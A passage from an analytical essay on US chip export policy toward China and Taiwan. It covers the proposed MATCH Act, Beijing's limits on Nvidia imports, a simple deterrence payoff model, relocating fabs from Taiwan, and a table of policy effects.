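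The main proposal is the MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026. According to CNAS (2026), it would ban sales and servicing of critical tools, including immersion scanners, for advanced fabs in China, while letting American- and allied-controlled fabs there keep operating. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* explains that the ban on the most important tools would cover the whole country, so a Chinese chipmaker couldn't use a shell company to get around it. The act would also end servicing for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

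The United States can't do this well alone, because the scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan. Under the March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), American agencies would seek matching controls from allied governments. A Taiwanese news report from December 5, 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, put the deadline for allies at 150 days and said Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill and vote before the holidays. The EU's trade commissioner objected that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable overreach of American law. JPMorgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

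ASML argues that a ban on exporting chipmaking equipment to China would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. ASML makes about a fifth of its sales in China, so it has a financial interest in opposing a ban, but its argument has merit. A complete ban would leave Chinese chipmakers with no alternative to domestic tools, which would give Chinese toolmakers customers and the production data they lack.

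Still, if China is about a decade away from large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips with its own scanners, a ban could slow its chipmaking for much of that time, even if the ban also brought that production forward by two or three years. The servicing ban would have the quickest effect, because SMIC's machines need regular adjustment. It would also hurt production of ordinary chips, which would make China more dependent on Taiwan, provided Taiwan could still supply it.

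### Can Washington restore China's dependence?

Beijing decides how many chips China imports, even when Washington allows their sale. The Institute for Progress noted in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned two of Nvidia's slowed-down chips, the H20 and RTX 6000D. The institute expected the H200 to sell much better because China had no equivalent and hadn't restricted it. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing then limited imports of it too.

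In the invented example, Thompson's plan gives a payoff of −60 because China can buy 80% of the AI processors it needs but can't make. If Beijing lets in only a quarter of the chips it could buy, a falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the payoff rises to −12, which removes most of the restraint.

Thompson's proposal to let Huawei use TSMC now faces opposition from the Chinese and American governments. Chinese regulators have considered banning companies from using foreign chipmakers for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 also makes it harder for factories and packaging companies to accept advanced designs from firms that Washington hasn't approved.

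Beijing's caution is reasonable. Suppose relying on imports saves China 30 units of money a year compared with supporting its own industry, but a cut-off without that industry would cost 300. Supporting the industry is then worth the money if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 10%. Chinese planners could easily believe it is higher. The Next Web, a technology news site, lists new American restrictions in 2022, 2023 and 2024, before Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 chip in January 2026. Even a friendly president couldn't promise lasting access, because bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, according to a November report by ABC News.

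Sales of American chips might still slow China's chip programme somewhat if companies put less effort into adapting their software to Huawei's Ascend chips. But the Institute for Progress points out that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so most American sales would add to the supply of domestic chips rather than replace them. Even if Huawei moved its orders to TSMC, other Chinese designers would be eager to use the capacity it freed at SMIC.

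Washington could therefore make Chinese companies use more Taiwanese-made AI chips, but it probably couldn't make Beijing stop developing its own. It would have a better chance of preserving the dependence that already exists. Xiaomi, Oppo and many other Chinese manufacturers still use processors from TSMC, and Beijing hasn't been able to replace them. China still received 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, a paper from the Swedish research institute ISDP. Further American restrictions on ordinary chips would remove some of the restraint this dependence places on Beijing and do little to slow Chinese AI.

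### Moving production out of Taiwan

The United States can also reduce its own dependence. Thompson wants it to subsidise fabs for older chips and guarantee Intel enough orders to become a real alternative to TSMC. He suggests, for example, that the government subsidise Nvidia chips made by Intel or, if Nvidia refuses, buy Intel's AI chips and let start-ups use them for free. He accepts that this would take years, and thinks China's dependence on Taiwan is needed as protection in the meantime.

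More production elsewhere would reduce R, the rival's loss, and so Beijing's benefit from stopping TSMC. But it could also make American intervention less likely. Suppose new plants reduce rR, the value Beijing places on America's loss, from 60 to 20, and that China would lose 500 if America intervened. The reduction of 40 would offset a fall of 8 percentage points in the chance of intervention, since 8% of 500 is 40. If that chance fell further, the new plants would make war more attractive to Beijing overall.

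The years before the plants are ready could be risky, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn. This danger depends on the spoiler motive, which is probably weak. The sensible response is to finish the plants sooner, starting with those for packaging, because delaying them would prolong the risk.

Many people in Taiwan want to keep the most advanced production at home. Thompson notes that Taiwan's government bars TSMC from exporting its newest processes, and that Donald Trump has some basis for saying Taiwan uses the company as leverage to secure American protection. In October 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed Taiwanese press reports about Trump's prediction that America would soon have half the world's chip capacity. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he didn't know how Trump had calculated that, and expected Taiwan to still have 70–80% of world production in 2035.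 He probably meant advanced chips, since ISDP puts Taiwan's share of all chips at 60% in 2024.

Others in Taiwan are more worried. Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, warned that the loss of money, staff, technology and orders could weaken the silicon shield within two to five years. The Global Times has reason to publicise such doubts, but they are fairly common in Taiwan. If Kung is right, the shield will weaken much more slowly, and the United States will also remain vulnerable for longer.

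ISDP advises Taiwan not to rely on chips for protection. It recommends many small, mobile weapons that could delay an invasion until help arrived. Defense Priorities thinks the belief that chips protect Taiwan has probably helped keep its defence spending low. Taiwan now plans to spend more than 3% of its GDP on defence. That spending would increase China's losses in an invasion even if neither China nor the United States needed Taiwanese chips.

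### Goldstein's warning

In November 2026, Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist, welcomed TSMC's plans to spend about $250 billion in Arizona but worried that the investment could draw the United States into a war. He feared the money would come to look like "a large bribe", giving America an economic interest in protecting Taiwan that he thought could not justify a war.

This seems to contradict the worry that plants in Arizona will make America care less about Taiwan, but both could be right at different times. For the next few years, the Arizona plants will need Taiwan's packaging and engineers, so companies and politicians who benefit from the plants will have a reason to want the island protected. That reason will weaken once the plants can operate without Taiwan.

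Goldstein is right that a chip shortage, however expensive, would be a poor reason to risk nuclear war. Reducing the shortage in advance would be much safer than fighting to prevent it. But if Washington announced that it would not defend Taiwan's fabs, Beijing would expect a smaller response to an attack. Expanding chip production elsewhere without such an announcement would give future presidents more choice about whether to fight.

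The effects below assume that other policies stay as they are.

| Policy | China's loss if TSMC's factories stop | America's loss if they stop | Chinese AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell Nvidia's best chips | Rises a little; more if Beijing lifts its limits | Little change | Rises quickly if sales are large |
| Let Huawei use TSMC | Rises, if Beijing allows it | Little change | Rises |
| Sell only chips that match China's own | Rises slightly | Little change | Rises with the number sold |
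| Rent compute in foreign data centres | Rises, because Washington can also end access to existing machines | Little change | Rises while access lasts |
| Keep supplying phone and other ordinary chips | Stays high | No change | Little change |
| Ban AI chip sales | Falls a little | Little change | Falls, especially in the next few years |
| Ban tool sales and servicing | Rises for chips that China can still buy from Taiwan | Little change | Falls for several years; Chinese tools may improve sooner |
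| Build fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan | Little change at first | Falls, mainly from 2028 | Little change |
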